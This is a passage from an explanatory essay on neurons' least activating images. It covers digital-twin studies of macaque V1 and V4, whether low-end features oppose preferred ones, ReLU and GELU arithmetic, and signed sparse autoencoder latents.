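In both macaque areas, the least activating images were about as coherent as the most activating ones. The table shows how many neurons remained at each stage. The last two columns give the number of neurons whose images were significantly more similar to each other than to random images, after correcting for the number of neurons tested.

| Area | Recorded | Twin accurate enough | Non-sparse | Coherent high end | Coherent low end |
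|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 453 | 443 | 315 | 293 | 281 |
| Macaque V4 | 394 | 205 | 168 | 168 | 168 |

The least activating images were coherent for every V4 neuron tested and for 89 per cent of the V1 neurons tested. Some of the V1 exceptions may be due to DreamSim, which captures colour and texture better than the simple edges that V1 neurons respond to. Of all recorded neurons, 62 per cent in V1 and 43 per cent in V4 had coherent least activating images. Most of the remaining V4 neurons had twins that were too inaccurate to test, so their least activating images may also be coherent.

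The d′ values are better evidence than the counts of significant neurons. Each image is in nine of the 45 pairs, so one odd image changes nine similarities, and a test that treats the pairs as independent gives p-values that are too small. However, Franke et al. also compared sets of random images with each other, and the neurons' d′ values were clearly higher than those of the random sets.

The d′ values may not carry over to photographs, which vary in many more ways than the rendered scenes used here. Each scene shows one of ten simple objects covered in one texture, in front of a background with another. The textures belong to 47 categories, such as striped, chequered and marbled, so on average more than 4,000 scenes have an object with a texture from any one category. If a striped surface suppresses a neuron, ten very similar striped scenes are easy to find. This does not make the comparison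 with random scenes unfair, because those contain the same kinds of objects and textures.

For photographs, the evidence comes from visual inspection. The V1 examples show edges and stripes in both the least and most activating images, and the V4 examples show particular contours, colours and textures. The project page of Franke et al. has a viewer for browsing individual V4 neurons' images, from least to most activating.

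The mouse recordings covered 598 neurons in V1 and 476 in two neighbouring areas, LM and LI, which help mice recognise objects. The researchers showed eight mice 5,000 images once each and another 100 images ten times each, then built twins that passed the same accuracy test for over 90 per cent of the neurons. They screened 200,000 greyscale images and describe both the most and the least activating images as coherent in all three areas. But they base this on example neurons and give no d′ values, so the mouse results support the macaque results but don't measure the same thing.

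### What idealised cells would show

It would be unsurprising for a neuron's least activating images to share a feature if this happened in every plausible model of a neuron. To check, Franke et al. simulated the two textbook types of V1 neuron, simple and complex cells, and ran 200,000 images through them. Both simulated cells started from a Gabor filter, a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges.

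A simple cell computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with one such filter as its weights, so its ideal least activating image is the negative of its ideal most activating image. The simulated cell's least activating images therefore had the same orientation as its most activating ones, with the light and dark stripes shifted, and they were coherent for this reason alone.

A complex cell responds to stripes of a certain orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. The usual model squares the outputs of two filters whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle and adds them, like the unit with two squares in the previous section. The twins for V1 took images of 93 by 93 pixels, or 8,649 numbers. The modeled cell responds to only two of the 8,649 dimensions, so any image made up of the other 8,647 gives a response of zero. The simulated complex cell's least activating images were therefore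 a jumble.

Real V1 neurons fitted neither textbook model. Their least activating images were coherent, unlike a complex cell's, but often differed from the most activating ones in orientation, stripe width or texture as well as in stripe position. So the models don't explain why the least activating images of real neurons are coherent.

The coherence test may have excluded real neurons that respond like the simulated complex cell, weakly to most images and strongly to a few. Such a sparse response distribution might have a skewness above 2, and neurons above that value were not tested. The figures of 281 out of 315 and 168 out of 168 apply only to neurons that the researchers selected because their responses had room to vary at the low end.

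Another useful control would be to test twins with random weights. A V4 twin is mostly a weighted sum of ResNet50 features, and DreamSim also relies on features from deep networks. Images with extreme values on the same weighted sum tend to share features, so a random twin's most activating images might also be coherent, and so might its least activating images. The coherence found for real neurons would still hold, because their twins predict recorded responses. But the result would suggest that coherence is common to many weighted sums of such features and needs no special arrangement in the cortex.

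### Whether the images suppress real neurons

A twin's least activating images could share a feature that has nothing to do with the neuron. For instance, the twin might have mistakenly learned to predict a low response to all striped images. Franke et al. therefore checked the twins against the recordings. For each neuron, they took the test image with the lowest predicted response and checked where the neuron's recorded response to it ranked among its responses to all the test images.

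For non-sparse neurons, the image predicted to give the lowest response usually ranked near the bottom, and the neuron fired less than it did during the grey screen. For sparse neurons, the predicted image's ranks were spread nearly evenly from lowest to highest, as they would be if the image were picked at random. The same twins did find the images with the highest responses.

This failure makes sense if a sparse neuron responds to nearly all images at about its resting rate, because the differences between its low responses are then mostly noise. The twin's output never becomes flat, so it still ranks all the images, but its ranking of the lowest ones gives no information about the neuron. Even if the ten lowest images looked alike, the similarity would come from the twin. The digital twins therefore give no reason to think that a sparse neuron's least activating images share a feature.

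The images in this check came from the ordinary test set. The monkeys never saw the images selected with the twins from more than a million. To test those, the researchers used a second set of models, which they call evaluators. For V1, the evaluator had the same design as the twin but was trained from different random weights. For V4, a retrained twin would have contained the same ResNet50, so they trained a network with a different design from scratch. The evaluators also placed the least activating images in the lowest percentiles, compared with 200,000 images of matched size and contrast.

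If two models agree, the images are unlikely to be the result of a quirk in one of them. But the twins and evaluators learned from the same recordings, so they could share errors that come from the data.

In the recordings described in the previous section, Gondur and colleagues did show monkeys the images that the models had picked. Real V4 neurons responded weakly to the images predicted to activate them least, and across more than 50 neurons, responses fell significantly below the blank-screen rate (p < 0.001).

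The two experiments have different weaknesses. Gondur et al. measured the blank-screen rate straight after each image, when a rebound could have raised it. Franke et al. measured it before the first image of a trial, so no image could have caused a rebound. But their images followed one another without a break, so a response could include after-effects of the previous image or of neuronal fatigue. Gondur et al. flashed their images briefly, separated by grey, to limit such effects. Since both groups found suppression below baseline, neither rebound nor fatigue is likely to explain all of it.

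### Objections to the evidence

The journal eLife published Franke et al. with an assessment that called the evidence for their main claim "compelling". The reviewers still raised several objections, and the researchers responded by revising the text without adding new analyses.

One reviewer pointed out that nobody had validated the twins' responses to the much larger set of screened images, so readers would have to trust that ResNet50 captures what V4 neurons respond to. Franke et al. replied that twins allow tests that are impossible in an animal, and cited the evaluators as evidence that the results don't depend on one model. Gondur and colleagues' recordings address the doubt about suppression better, because they came from different monkeys, electrodes and models, and the predicted images did suppress real V4 neurons. However, Gondur and colleagues did not measure coherence with d′,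 so the evidence that a neuron's least activating images are alike still comes mainly from one research group.

The same reviewer worried that only half of the V4 neurons had accurate twins. Franke et al. attribute this to the complexity of V4 neurons and to information that the twins lacked, such as the surroundings of the cropped image and the images shown just before. They argue that leaving out the poorly predicted neurons protects the result, and it does for the neurons that remain. But if neurons with a simple, consistent preference are easier to predict, the remaining neurons may be more coherent than those left out, and the true share of V4 neurons with a coherent low end could be well below 100 per cent.

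Contrast is a more specific concern. Images with the same L2 norm can still differ in how much they affect a neuron, so some of the least activating images might rank low only because they are weak stimuli. Franke et al. accepted the point and now state that they cannot entirely rule out such effects, particularly for the least activating images.

One of their own results makes it unlikely that contrast explains most of the coherence. When they ran each neuron's least activating images through the twins of the other neurons in the same area, many twins predicted unusually strong responses and many predicted unusually weak ones. Random images did not have this effect. If the least activating images were weak stimuli in general, almost all the twins should have predicted weak responses.

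Another concern is that DreamSim reflects human judgements, while the neurons belonged to macaques. Franke et al. replied that they used DreamSim only to describe the images, and that macaques and humans have similar visual systems and largely agree about which natural images look alike. They are working on a replacement based on macaque recordings. But a human measure is more useful for explaining a neuron to other people, because this kind of explanation works only if people can see what the examples have in common.

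The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off at a skewness of 2 is arbitrary, but say that their main findings do not depend on it. The neurons form a continuum with no gap at that value. The ability to predict the lowest responses disappears somewhere along this continuum, so plotting d′ and the accuracy of the low-end predictions against skewness, without a cut-off, would be informative.

### Several features at one end

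Ten images can have a high d′ without all sharing a feature. Suppose five show red stripes and five show green dots. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are within a group and 25 are across groups. If pairs within a group have a similarity of 0.7 and pairs across groups have a similarity of 0.4, the same as random images, the average is 0.53. With the same spread for random images as before, d′ is about 1.1. The set would count as coherent, although no single description fits all ten images. If the images instead formed five matching pairs, each with a different feature, d′ would be about 0.4, which would count as low.

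Researchers noticed this problem in the most activating images years ago. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) set out to show each kind of image that activates an artificial unit. They worked with a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For a unit inside the network, they took the 1,000 validation images that activated it most (2 per cent of the set) and described each image by the activations in the unit's layer. They reduced these descriptions to two dimensions, divided the images into clusters and averaged the 15 images closest to the centre of each cluster. They then synthesised an image from each blurry average, instead of starting from random noise.

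For each unit that stands for a whole class, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the training photographs of that class. The results for the "grocery store" unit included rows of produce, a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. The "bow tie" unit had separate images for a tie on a white background, one or two people wearing bow ties, and cats wearing them. They concluded that units in all layers respond to several kinds of image, and that units in higher layers respond to more kinds.

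The evidence is that the clusters look different from one another, as do the images synthesised from them. The number of clusters is not evidence by itself, because the researcher chooses it (ten for the class units). The work also covers only the high end of the activation range.

The same approach could be used at the low end, where a larger sample would be important because ten out of 200,000 scenes is only one in 20,000. If stripes suppress a neuron slightly more than dots do, the ten lowest images may all show stripes, and the dots may only appear further up the ranking. The coherence that Franke et al. measured is therefore compatible with several unrelated features suppressing the same neuron. Clustering the lowest 1,000 images could show whether they do.

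### Artificial units

There seems to be no published measurement of how coherent the least activating images of artificial units are. Research on coherence in artificial networks has concentrated on the most activating images. For instance, *DUNE* (2026), a paper on untangling polysemantic units, uses a grid of the nine images that most strongly activate each unit. Three vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, compare the grids of two units and choose the grid that better fits a single, nameable concept. One model chose a grid of small dogs over one that contained sea creatures, a sleeping kitten and a roof. The paper also measures how similar the network's representations of a unit's top images are.

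A remark by Gondur and colleagues is the closest thing to evidence about the least activating images. When they summed three or more artificial units to imitate a mixed recording, the images with the lowest totals shared no discernible feature, whereas the least activating images of real V4 neurons looked alike. They reported this as an impression and did not measure it. The units' activations were also taken after the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so many images probably tied for the lowest total. Images picked from such a tie would look unrelated regardless of how the units respond before the ReLU.

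The coherence of the least activating images before the ReLU probably varies a lot between units. First-layer units compute weighted sums of pixels, as simple cells do, so their least activating images should be as coherent as their most activating ones. The curve detector that Hamblin and colleagues analysed also had coherent least activating images, which showed curves at opposing orientations.

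In deeper layers of a ReLU network, the inputs to a unit are usually zero or positive, so only inputs with negative weights can push the pre-ReLU activation below the bias. If a unit has one large negative weight, say −3 from a wheel detector, its least activating images should be full of wheels. If it instead has thirty negative weights of −0.1 from detectors of unrelated things, many different combinations of those things can produce the same low value, and the images may have little in common. Finding out which case is more typical of deep layers requires examining real networks.

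The test would be simple to run on a network, because it needs no recordings or trained twin. For each unit, a researcher could rank a large set of photographs by pre-ReLU activation, crop them to the receptive field and compute d′ for the ten highest and ten lowest. Repeating this for units with the same inputs but randomly shuffled weights would show how much coherence comes from the layer's features alone. The similarity measure should come from a different network, because measuring similarity with the layer's own activations would make images with similar effects on the unit look alike almost by definition.

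## Is the low-end feature the opposite of the high-end feature?

A neuron's least activating images can share a feature unrelated to its preferred feature. For example, a neuron might fire most for red stripes and least for spirals, but a spiral is not the opposite of a red stripe. The low-end feature is an *anti-feature* only if it is opposite to the preferred one along a dimension that people can recognise, such as light to dark. In an artificial network, whether a unit has an anti-feature depends partly on its layer because of the arithmetic of the ReLU.

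### Four possible relations

The low-end feature can stand in at least four relations to the high-end feature:

1. It can be the same pattern with its sign reversed. The two-pixel unit with weights +1 and −1 has its highest activation for white on the left and black on the right, and its lowest for black on the left and white on the right.
2. It can be the same kind of thing with another value of some property. The curve detector that Hamblin and colleagues analysed has curves at both ends, but they face different ways.
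3. It can be an unrelated feature that suppresses the neuron. A unit with a positive weight from a wheel detector and a large negative weight from a fur detector would have wheels at the top of its ranking and fur at the bottom.
4. It can be a separate feature that the network stores at the other end of the same direction to save space. An example is the toy network that stores features A and B at 1 and −1.

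An anti-feature can be a reversed pattern or a changed value, such as a different orientation, and sometimes these are the same. Reversing the light and dark sides of a straight edge has the same effect as turning the edge by 180 degrees. But reversing light and dark in an image of a black curve on white paper gives a white curve on black paper that bends the same way. The low end of the curve detector is a curve in a different orientation, so reversing the pixels would not produce it.

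To test whether the two features differ only in the value of one property, a researcher can vary that property in a most activating image and keep everything else fixed. If rotating a curve in small steps takes the activation from its maximum to its minimum, orientation is the dimension that connects the two ends. Other pairs, such as a wheel and fur, can't be connected by changing a single property.

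An unrelated suppressing feature is harder to distinguish from a separate feature stored in the same direction, because the ranked images look the same in both cases. The two cases differ in whether later layers can recover the low-end feature. In the toy network, the output layer recovers B from a negative h. A ReLU unit with fur at its low end outputs zero when fur is present, so later layers can't detect fur from that unit alone. A single ReLU unit therefore can't store a second feature at its low end. A direction that spans several units can, because the difference between two units' activations can be positive or negative even though neither activation is ever negative.

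### Why depth should matter

The following argument is inferred from how ReLU networks compute, not from experiments. Before the ReLU, a unit computes f = w·h + b, where h is the list of its inputs. If h has a fixed length and its entries can be positive or negative, f is highest when h points along w and lowest when h points along −w, as in the earlier calculation for a weighted sum of pixels. In the first layer, h is a patch of pixels measured as differences from an average grey, so its entries can be positive or negative, and the reversed patch is also a valid image.

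From the second layer of a ReLU network onwards, the inputs have normally been through a ReLU, so none of them is negative. Reversing w turns every positive weight into a negative number, and no image can produce a negative input. The lowest possible f must come from somewhere else. Let w⁺ be the list of positive weights, with zeros in place of the negative ones, and let w⁻ be the sizes of the negative weights, with zeros in place of the positive ones. Then w = w⁺ − w⁻. If the unit has weights of both signs and h has length c:

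highest f = c‖w⁺‖₂ + b, when h points along w⁺

lowest f = −c‖w⁻‖₂ + b, when h points along w⁻

No input has both a positive and a negative weight, so the input patterns at the two ends have no active inputs in common. They are at right angles to each other (w⁺·w⁻ = 0) rather than opposite.

A unit with weights w = (2, −3, 0) and a bias of zero shows the difference. Its three inputs come from detectors of wheels, fur and sky.

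| Range of each input | Highest f | Lowest f |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 5, at (1, −1, any) | −5, at (−1, 1, any) |
| 0 to 1 | 2, at (1, 0, any) | −3, at (0, 1, any) |

If the inputs could be negative, the lowest activation would come from the reverse of the pattern that gives the highest. With inputs between 0 and 1, the maximum depends on the wheel detector and the minimum on the fur detector, while sky affects neither. The wheel input is already at 0 when a photograph has no wheels, so only fur can lower the activation further. The unit's most activating images would show wheels without fur, but most photographs of wheels contain no fur anyway, so a viewer would be unlikely to guess from them that fur matters.

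Deeper layers can still have anti-features. A layer can contain separate detectors for a pattern and its opposite, and a later unit can weight one positively and the other negatively. InceptionV1's curve detectors work this way. But training has to produce this arrangement, whereas in the first layer the opposition follows directly from the arithmetic.

Anti-features, low-end features that are the opposite of the high-end feature, probably arise more easily for some features than for others. Lines and curves come in every orientation, so a layer that detects one orientation probably also detects the opposing one. It is unclear what the opposite of a dog's head would be. Reversing the pixels does not produce one, because a photographic negative of a dog's head is still recognisable as a dog's head. If this reasoning is right, anti-features should be universal in the first layer, common among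 simple shapes and rare among objects.

The argument has two limits. First, real images can't produce every combination of non-negative inputs, so the least activating photograph may be far from the ideal pattern w⁻. Second, the argument applies only where a unit's inputs are non-negative, and many newer vision networks, including the transformers discussed below, pass both positive and negative values between layers.

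### From colour reversal to arbitrary pairs

Hamblin and colleagues compared features' most and least activating images in several layers of InceptionV1 and found that the two were less related in deeper layers. In the first layer, Conv2d0, the least activating images were roughly the most activating ones with their colours reversed. For example, one feature's most activating images had orange above black, while its least activating images had black above orange.

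The photographic negative of orange above black is blue above white, not black above orange. But for a unit that subtracts the colour of the lower half of its patch from that of the upper half, both images reverse the activation exactly. With red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, orange is (1, 0.5, 0) and black is (0, 0, 0), so the difference is (1, 0.5, 0). Exchanging the halves gives (−1, −0.5, 0). Blue above white, or (0, 0.5, 1) minus (1, 1, 1), also gives (−1, −0.5, 0). The first-layer result therefore fits the derivation, even though the dataset need not contain exact negatives.

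In mixed5a, a late layer whose units respond to complex content, the relation between the low-end and high-end features seemed arbitrary. The curve detector with opposing curves at its two ends is in mixed3b, a middle layer. It is one unit from an unusually well-studied family, so it shows that a middle layer can have an anti-feature but not how often this happens.

To check these impressions, Hamblin and colleagues asked 48 people to find the least activating image of a feature after seeing only its most activating ones. They used 15 features from each of three layers: Conv2d0, the middle layer mixed4a and mixed5a. Each trial went as follows:

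1. The participant saw six image crops that strongly activated the feature (the second to seventh highest in the ImageNet validation set).
2. Next to them were nine other crops: the most activating one, the least activating one and seven distractors.
3. The participant picked the crop that they thought would activate the feature most.
4. From the remaining eight, the participant picked the crop that they thought would activate it least.
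5. The participant then saw the correct answers.

The distractors' activations were within two standard deviations of the feature's average. The researchers chose only crops that produced a lot of activity in the layer overall, so that the distractors wouldn't look like empty background next to the two targets. Participants finished all 15 features of one layer before starting the next, so they could learn a rule such as "swap the colours" from the feedback.

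People were good at finding the new most activating image in all three layers. They found the least activating image significantly more often in the first layer than in the middle and late layers (p ≈ 0.00001). A participant who had found the most activating image and then guessed the least activating one would be right one time in eight. Hamblin and colleagues conclude that people can work out a feature's opposite in the first layer, but not easily in later layers.

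The researchers grouped the layer's activation patterns into 1,000 clusters and used the centres of randomly chosen clusters as feature directions, rather than using single units. A cluster centre lies where many image patches produce similar activity, so this method favours directions with a recognisable high end but does not constrain the low end. The low ends may therefore be more arbitrary than those of the network's own units. However, the example images for single units changed with depth in the same way as those for the clusters.

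The experiment was also limited to testing whether people could infer the low end without having seen it. Someone might guess that a unit for vertical stripes is least active for a blank wall, when it is actually least active for horizontal stripes. That person might still recognise vertical and horizontal stripes as opposites when shown both. A simple follow-up would be to show people the most and least activating images together and ask them to name the dimension along which they differ. As a control, the researchers could include pairs that combine the high end of one feature with the low end of another.

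People were already worse in mixed4a, directly after the layer with the curve detector. If the drop came only from the complexity of objects in late layers, a more gradual decline would be plausible. An early drop is consistent with the ReLU argument, because inputs are non-negative from the second layer on. But three layers with 15 features each are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### Whether V4 neurons pair their features by a rule

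The ReLU argument doesn't apply directly to the cortex, because a biological neuron can be suppressed below its baseline and the circuits that suppress it are mostly unknown. But we can still ask whether neurons with the same preferred feature also have the same anti-preferred feature, as they should if the two features are generally opposites.

Gondur and colleagues designed a test of this and first tried it on simulated V1 neurons. Each simulated neuron preferred edges at one orientation and responded least to edges at right angles to it. The test had three steps:

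1. Pick one neuron and list the neurons whose preferred orientations are closest to its own.
2. List the neurons whose anti-preferred orientations are closest to its own.
3. Count how many neurons are on both lists.

The overlap was high, as it should be, because two neurons whose preferred orientations differ by 10 degrees have anti-preferred orientations that also differ by 10 degrees, which makes them neighbours at both ends. The same would hold for any features represented as vectors if each neuron's low-end feature were the negative of its high-end feature. For two neurons with high-end features p and q, the distance between the low-end features would be ‖(−p) − (−q)‖ = ‖p − q‖.

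The researchers then shuffled the two features within each neuron. The overlap stayed high because each neuron still had two orientations at right angles. When they shuffled features across neurons, so that one neuron's preferred orientation could be paired with another's anti-preferred orientation, the overlap fell sharply. The test can therefore detect a rule that links a neuron's preferred and anti-preferred features.

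For the 219 model neurons from V4, Gondur and colleagues described the images by 34 interpretable properties, such as colour, luminance, contrast, spatial frequency, and the size of curves and dots. The overlap between preferred and anti-preferred features was small, and completely shuffling the features made little difference. Repeating the test with descriptions from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, led to the same conclusion. The researchers infer that a V4 neuron's preferred and anti-preferred features appear to be drawn independently and at random from the same set of possible features, though they add that the result might change with more neurons.

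Two other analyses support this. In the first, Gondur and colleagues tested every model neuron on the 100 most and 100 least activating images of each of the others. Some pairs of neurons matched at both ends and others at only one. A neuron that responded strongly to another neuron's preferred images was rarely suppressed by the other neuron's anti-preferred images. In the second analysis, they subtracted the average properties of each neuron's anti-preferred images from those of its preferred images. The differences were large for individual neurons but averaged nearly zero across the population, so a property such as redness was about as likely to be at the low end as at the high end.

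The overlap test measures whether neurons share a common rule linking their high and low ends, not whether those ends are opposites. Suppose every neuron that prefers red objects has spirals at its low end, and every neuron that prefers blue objects has dots. The overlap would be high, although red is not the opposite of spirals. Now suppose two neurons both prefer red vertical stripes, but one responds least to green vertical stripes and the other to red horizontal stripes. Each has an anti-feature, one in colour and one in orientation, but they are neighbours only at the high end. Overlap would be low in a population of such neurons.

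The V4 result is therefore good evidence against a single rule that turns any preferred feature into its opposite, as a photographic negative does, but weaker evidence against each neuron having its own kind of opposite. Franke et al. reached a similar view from looking at images from V1 and V4. They saw no consistent opposition in orientation or any other dimension, but they had not yet measured the low-end and high-end features. They also point out that "opponency" could mean a contrast along one dimension or a joint change in several, such as orientation, texture and position. The narrower meaning is more useful for explaining a neuron, because almost any two images would be opposites if any joint change counted.

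The test on simulated neurons was also much easier than the one on V4. The simulated neurons were equally spaced along a single dimension, orientation, so they always had close neighbours. In a space of 34 properties, 219 neurons may be so spread out that even the nearest ones are not very similar, which could make a real rule hard to see. A better control would simulate 219 neurons with 34 properties, give them opposite features by a known rule and add a realistic amount of noise. If the overlap were high in that simulation and low for V4, the claim of independence would be much stronger.

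### A smooth range between unlike features

Franke et al. found that many V4 neurons respond in a graded way between their two ends. For each modelled neuron, they used DreamSim to measure how similar each of about 200,000 rendered images was to the neuron's most activating image and to its least activating image. Each image thus had two coordinates, and the researchers fitted the predicted response as a weighted sum of them:

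response ≈ α·(similarity to the most activating image) + β·(similarity to the least activating image) + constant

For many non-sparse neurons, the response rose with similarity to the most activating image and fell with similarity to the least activating one. The table shows the average share of variance in predicted V4 responses that the fit explained (R²).

| Reference images | Non-sparse neurons | Sparse neurons |
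|---|---|---|
| The neuron's most and least activating images | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Two random images | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Franke et al. also replaced only one of the two reference images with a random one. Replacing either image made the fit significantly worse for non-sparse neurons, but replacing the least activating image made almost no difference for sparse neurons. This agrees with the finding that the low ends of sparse neurons contain little information. The pattern in V1 was similar but weaker, probably because DreamSim handles simple edges poorly.

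An R² of 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. That is high for a fit based on two similarity scores, but it leaves 77 per cent of the variance unexplained. Random variation in firing can't account for the rest, because the responses came from digital twins, which always give the same output for the same image, so the fit misses much of what the twins learned about each neuron. Some of the gap between sparse and non-sparse neurons may be statistical, since a straight line fits poorly when responses are nearly flat for most images and very high for a few.

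It would be easy to conclude from the graded responses that the two ends are opposites, but any two images can serve as the ends of a graded scale. Let p, q and e be the descriptions of a piano, a banana and some new image, scaled so that their dot products measure similarity. A neuron could respond according to:

r = p·e − q·e = (p − q)·e

This neuron responds most to pianos, least to bananas, and in a perfectly graded way to everything in between. An image's similarities to the piano direction p and the banana direction q would explain all of the neuron's variance. But p and q can be at right angles, which makes them neither similar nor opposite. The axis p − q exists because the neuron subtracts the second similarity from the first.

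The control that replaced the least activating image with a random one is slight evidence against a reversal. If the description of the least activating image were the exact reverse of the description of the most activating one, with q = −p, then q·e would always equal −(p·e). The least activating image would add no information, so replacing it would not make the fit worse. For non-sparse neurons, replacing it did make the fit worse, so it added information that the most activating image lacked.

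Franke et al. also tested each neuron's most activating images on the other neurons' twins, as they had with the least activating ones. Many of the other twins responded strongly and a smaller number weakly, while intermediate responses were less common than for random images. The same images could thus be at the high end for one neuron and the low end for another. This also held when the images came from one monkey's neurons and the twins from another's. Some of the agreement in V4 may be due to the method, because the V4 twins for both monkeys all used the same ResNet50 features.

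These results fit the independence that Gondur and colleagues reported. Neurons seem to share a set of visual features, and each neuron has one of them at its high end and another at its low end. If so, no feature is inherently a low-end feature. Stripes might suppress one neuron and excite another, and be paired with a different feature in each.

For face-selective neurons, the low-end feature may be the opposite of the high-end feature. *The code for facial identity in the primate brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) found that these neurons respond in proportion to a face's position along an axis. That position is a weighted sum of the face's coordinates, and about 50 coordinates are enough to describe the faces. If the coordinates measure departures from an average face, they can be positive or negative, and reversing their signs usually produces another possible face. A neuron that responds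 most to faces wider than average would then respond least to faces narrower than average.

The same is true in the first layer of an artificial network, where the reverse of an image patch is another image patch. This works for faces because they all have the same parts in the same arrangement and differ by degrees. Photographs in general do not vary around an average in this way. Franke et al. ask whether the axes of V4 neurons could also be reduced to a small common set of dimensions. If so, it would be much easier to say what the opposite of a feature is.

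### Opposites stored in one direction

Studies of the cortex and of ReLU units examine the low end of a single neuron's range, but researchers have also looked for opposed features in directions that combine many units. Two features at opposite ends of one direction, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, are called an *antipodal pair*.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) represents the activity of DINO, a vision network trained on photographs without labels, as combinations of directions from a large dictionary. Each direction stands for a visual concept. Some form antipodal pairs, which point opposite ways along a signed axis. Franke et al. describe the ends of such axes as having opposite meanings, and contrast them with the unrelated features at the two ends of a biological neuron's response range.

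The geometry alone can't show that the two features have opposite meanings, because the toy networks have the same geometry with arbitrary features. But opposites are good candidates for sharing a direction because they can't occur together. A patch of an image can't be both brighter and darker than average, for example, so those two features never interfere with each other. If features were paired only to save space, some pairs would therefore be true opposites, and others would be features that seldom occur together.

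*Into the Rabbit Hull* also proposes another picture of DINO, in which directions matter less. Each part of an image is a mixture of a few landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. The weights in such a mixture can't be negative and add up to one:

x = λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + … + λₙaₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ = 1

If this picture is right, a weighted sum of the coordinates of x always reaches its lowest value at one of the landmarks. Suppose the landmarks are three animals, and a direction scores rabbits 0.9, cats 0.2 and fish −0.4. The lowest-ranked patches would be highly coherent, all showing fish, but only because fish has the lowest score of the animals available. Adding an animal with a score of −0.6 would replace it. This is an inference from the proposed geometry, which its proponents support with what they call empirical signals,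 and is not an established fact about DINO.

Opposed features also raise a practical problem for *sparse autoencoders*, a common tool for finding features in a network. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions d from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Most of the coefficients z, known as latents, are zero for any given input. In the usual designs none can be negative, so a signed property such as brightness needs two latents, one for brighter than average and one for darker. ReLU units have the same limitation. Hamblin and colleagues illustrate it with the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two ReLU units for every input because each unit can respond to only one sign.

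Many sparse autoencoders keep the k highest latents and set the rest to zero. *AbsTopK* (2025) instead keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, which can include strongly negative ones. Given 3.0, 1.0, −0.2 and −2.5 with k = 2, the usual method keeps 3.0 and 1.0, while AbsTopK keeps 3.0 and −2.5. On four language models, AbsTopK outperformed two standard designs in a set of probing and steering tasks. In a case study, one latent encoded contrasting concepts with its positive and negative values. These were text models, so the result does not show how common such contrasts are in vision.

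*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the idea by giving each latent two learned thresholds, one on each side of zero, instead of keeping a fixed number of latents. With thresholds of −1.5 and 0.8, for example, a latent would be off at −1 and 0.5 but on at −2 and 1. The thresholds determine only whether the latent is on, and a separate calculation sets its strength. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that signed latents effectively double the number of features a dictionary can hold without adding parameters. The paper tests signed latents on a small language model and on DINOv2, a successor to DINO.

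Putting two features in one signed latent is useful whether or not they are opposites. The latent can hold "brighter" and "darker", or "bicycle" and "snow" if those two rarely appear in the same place. Both pairings save a latent, and the second may lose very little accuracy. A researcher therefore can't tell from a good reconstruction score which kind of pair a latent contains. They have to look at the images at both ends and check whether a change in one property leads from one end to the other.

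## What the network does with inhibition

A unit's least activating images can share a feature, and the feature can even be the opposite of the preferred one, without having any effect on the rest of the network. Hamblin and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation in a ReLU network. Their argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU sets every negative activation to zero, which discards how negative the unit was.
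2. Later layers therefore cannot use that information.
3. So the purpose of negative weights is not to give units large negative activations.

In the ImageNet-trained networks that Hamblin and colleagues examined, slightly more than half of all weights were negative, so negative weights must do something. The researchers propose that these weights stop a unit from activating when it shouldn't. For example, a duck's bill is yellow and curved like a banana, so a banana detector needs a way to avoid responding to it.

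### Testing the argument for ReLU units

The first step is true by definition, but only where a ReLU directly follows the unit. In ResNet50, each block of layers adds its result to its input before applying the ReLU. If the input is 5, a result of −1 gives 4 and a result of −4 gives 1. The size of a negative value therefore affects the next layer here, even though the network uses ReLUs throughout.

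The second step is about one unit at a time. If fur inhibits a wheel unit, the next layer can still get information about the fur from a fur detector in the wheel unit's layer.

The way networks learn supports the third step. Training adjusts a unit's weights using the gradient, which is zero through a ReLU whenever the activation is negative. A photograph that already gives −0.2 therefore produces no gradient that would lower the activation to −1.2. Very negative values are presumably a by-product of weight changes driven by other images.

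So the argument holds for a unit with a ReLU directly after it. The least activating images can still show which inputs have large negative weights, but not whether those inputs ever cancel excitation in other images. For example, a tropical fish unit might have a large negative weight from a snow detector. Its least activating images would then be mostly pictures of snow, but hardly any photograph contains both snow and a tropical fish, so the snow detector would rarely cancel excitation caused by a fish.

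### Activation functions that let negative values through

Many newer networks don't use ReLUs. A common replacement is the GELU, which *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), a paper on efficient transformers, defines as

GELU(x) = x·F(x)

where F(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. For large positive x, F(x) is almost 1 and the value passes through nearly unchanged. For negative x, the output is a small negative number. The table applies both functions to the six negative values from the earlier ten-image example.

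| Value before the activation function | After a ReLU | After a GELU |
|---|---|---|
| −4.1 | 0 | −0.0001 |
| −2.3 | 0 | −0.025 |
| −0.9 | 0 | −0.166 |
| −0.6 | 0 | −0.165 |
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.084 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.046 |

The GELU's output is lowest when its input is about −0.75 and rises back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. The unit therefore sends almost nothing to the next layer for the image that inhibits it most, at −4.1, and sends its most negative signals for the images at −0.9 and −0.6. For a GELU unit, ranking images before and after the activation function gives different sets of least activating images, even without any ties.

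Language models use these small negative outputs. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied neurons whose values before the activation function are distributed least like a bell curve. They set only the negative values of these neurons to zero. This would change nothing in a ReLU network, because ReLU sets negative values to zero anyway. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, zeroing the negative values of 2 per cent of the neurons in each layer doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In Qwen3 8B, doubling perplexity took 5 per cent of the neurons. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

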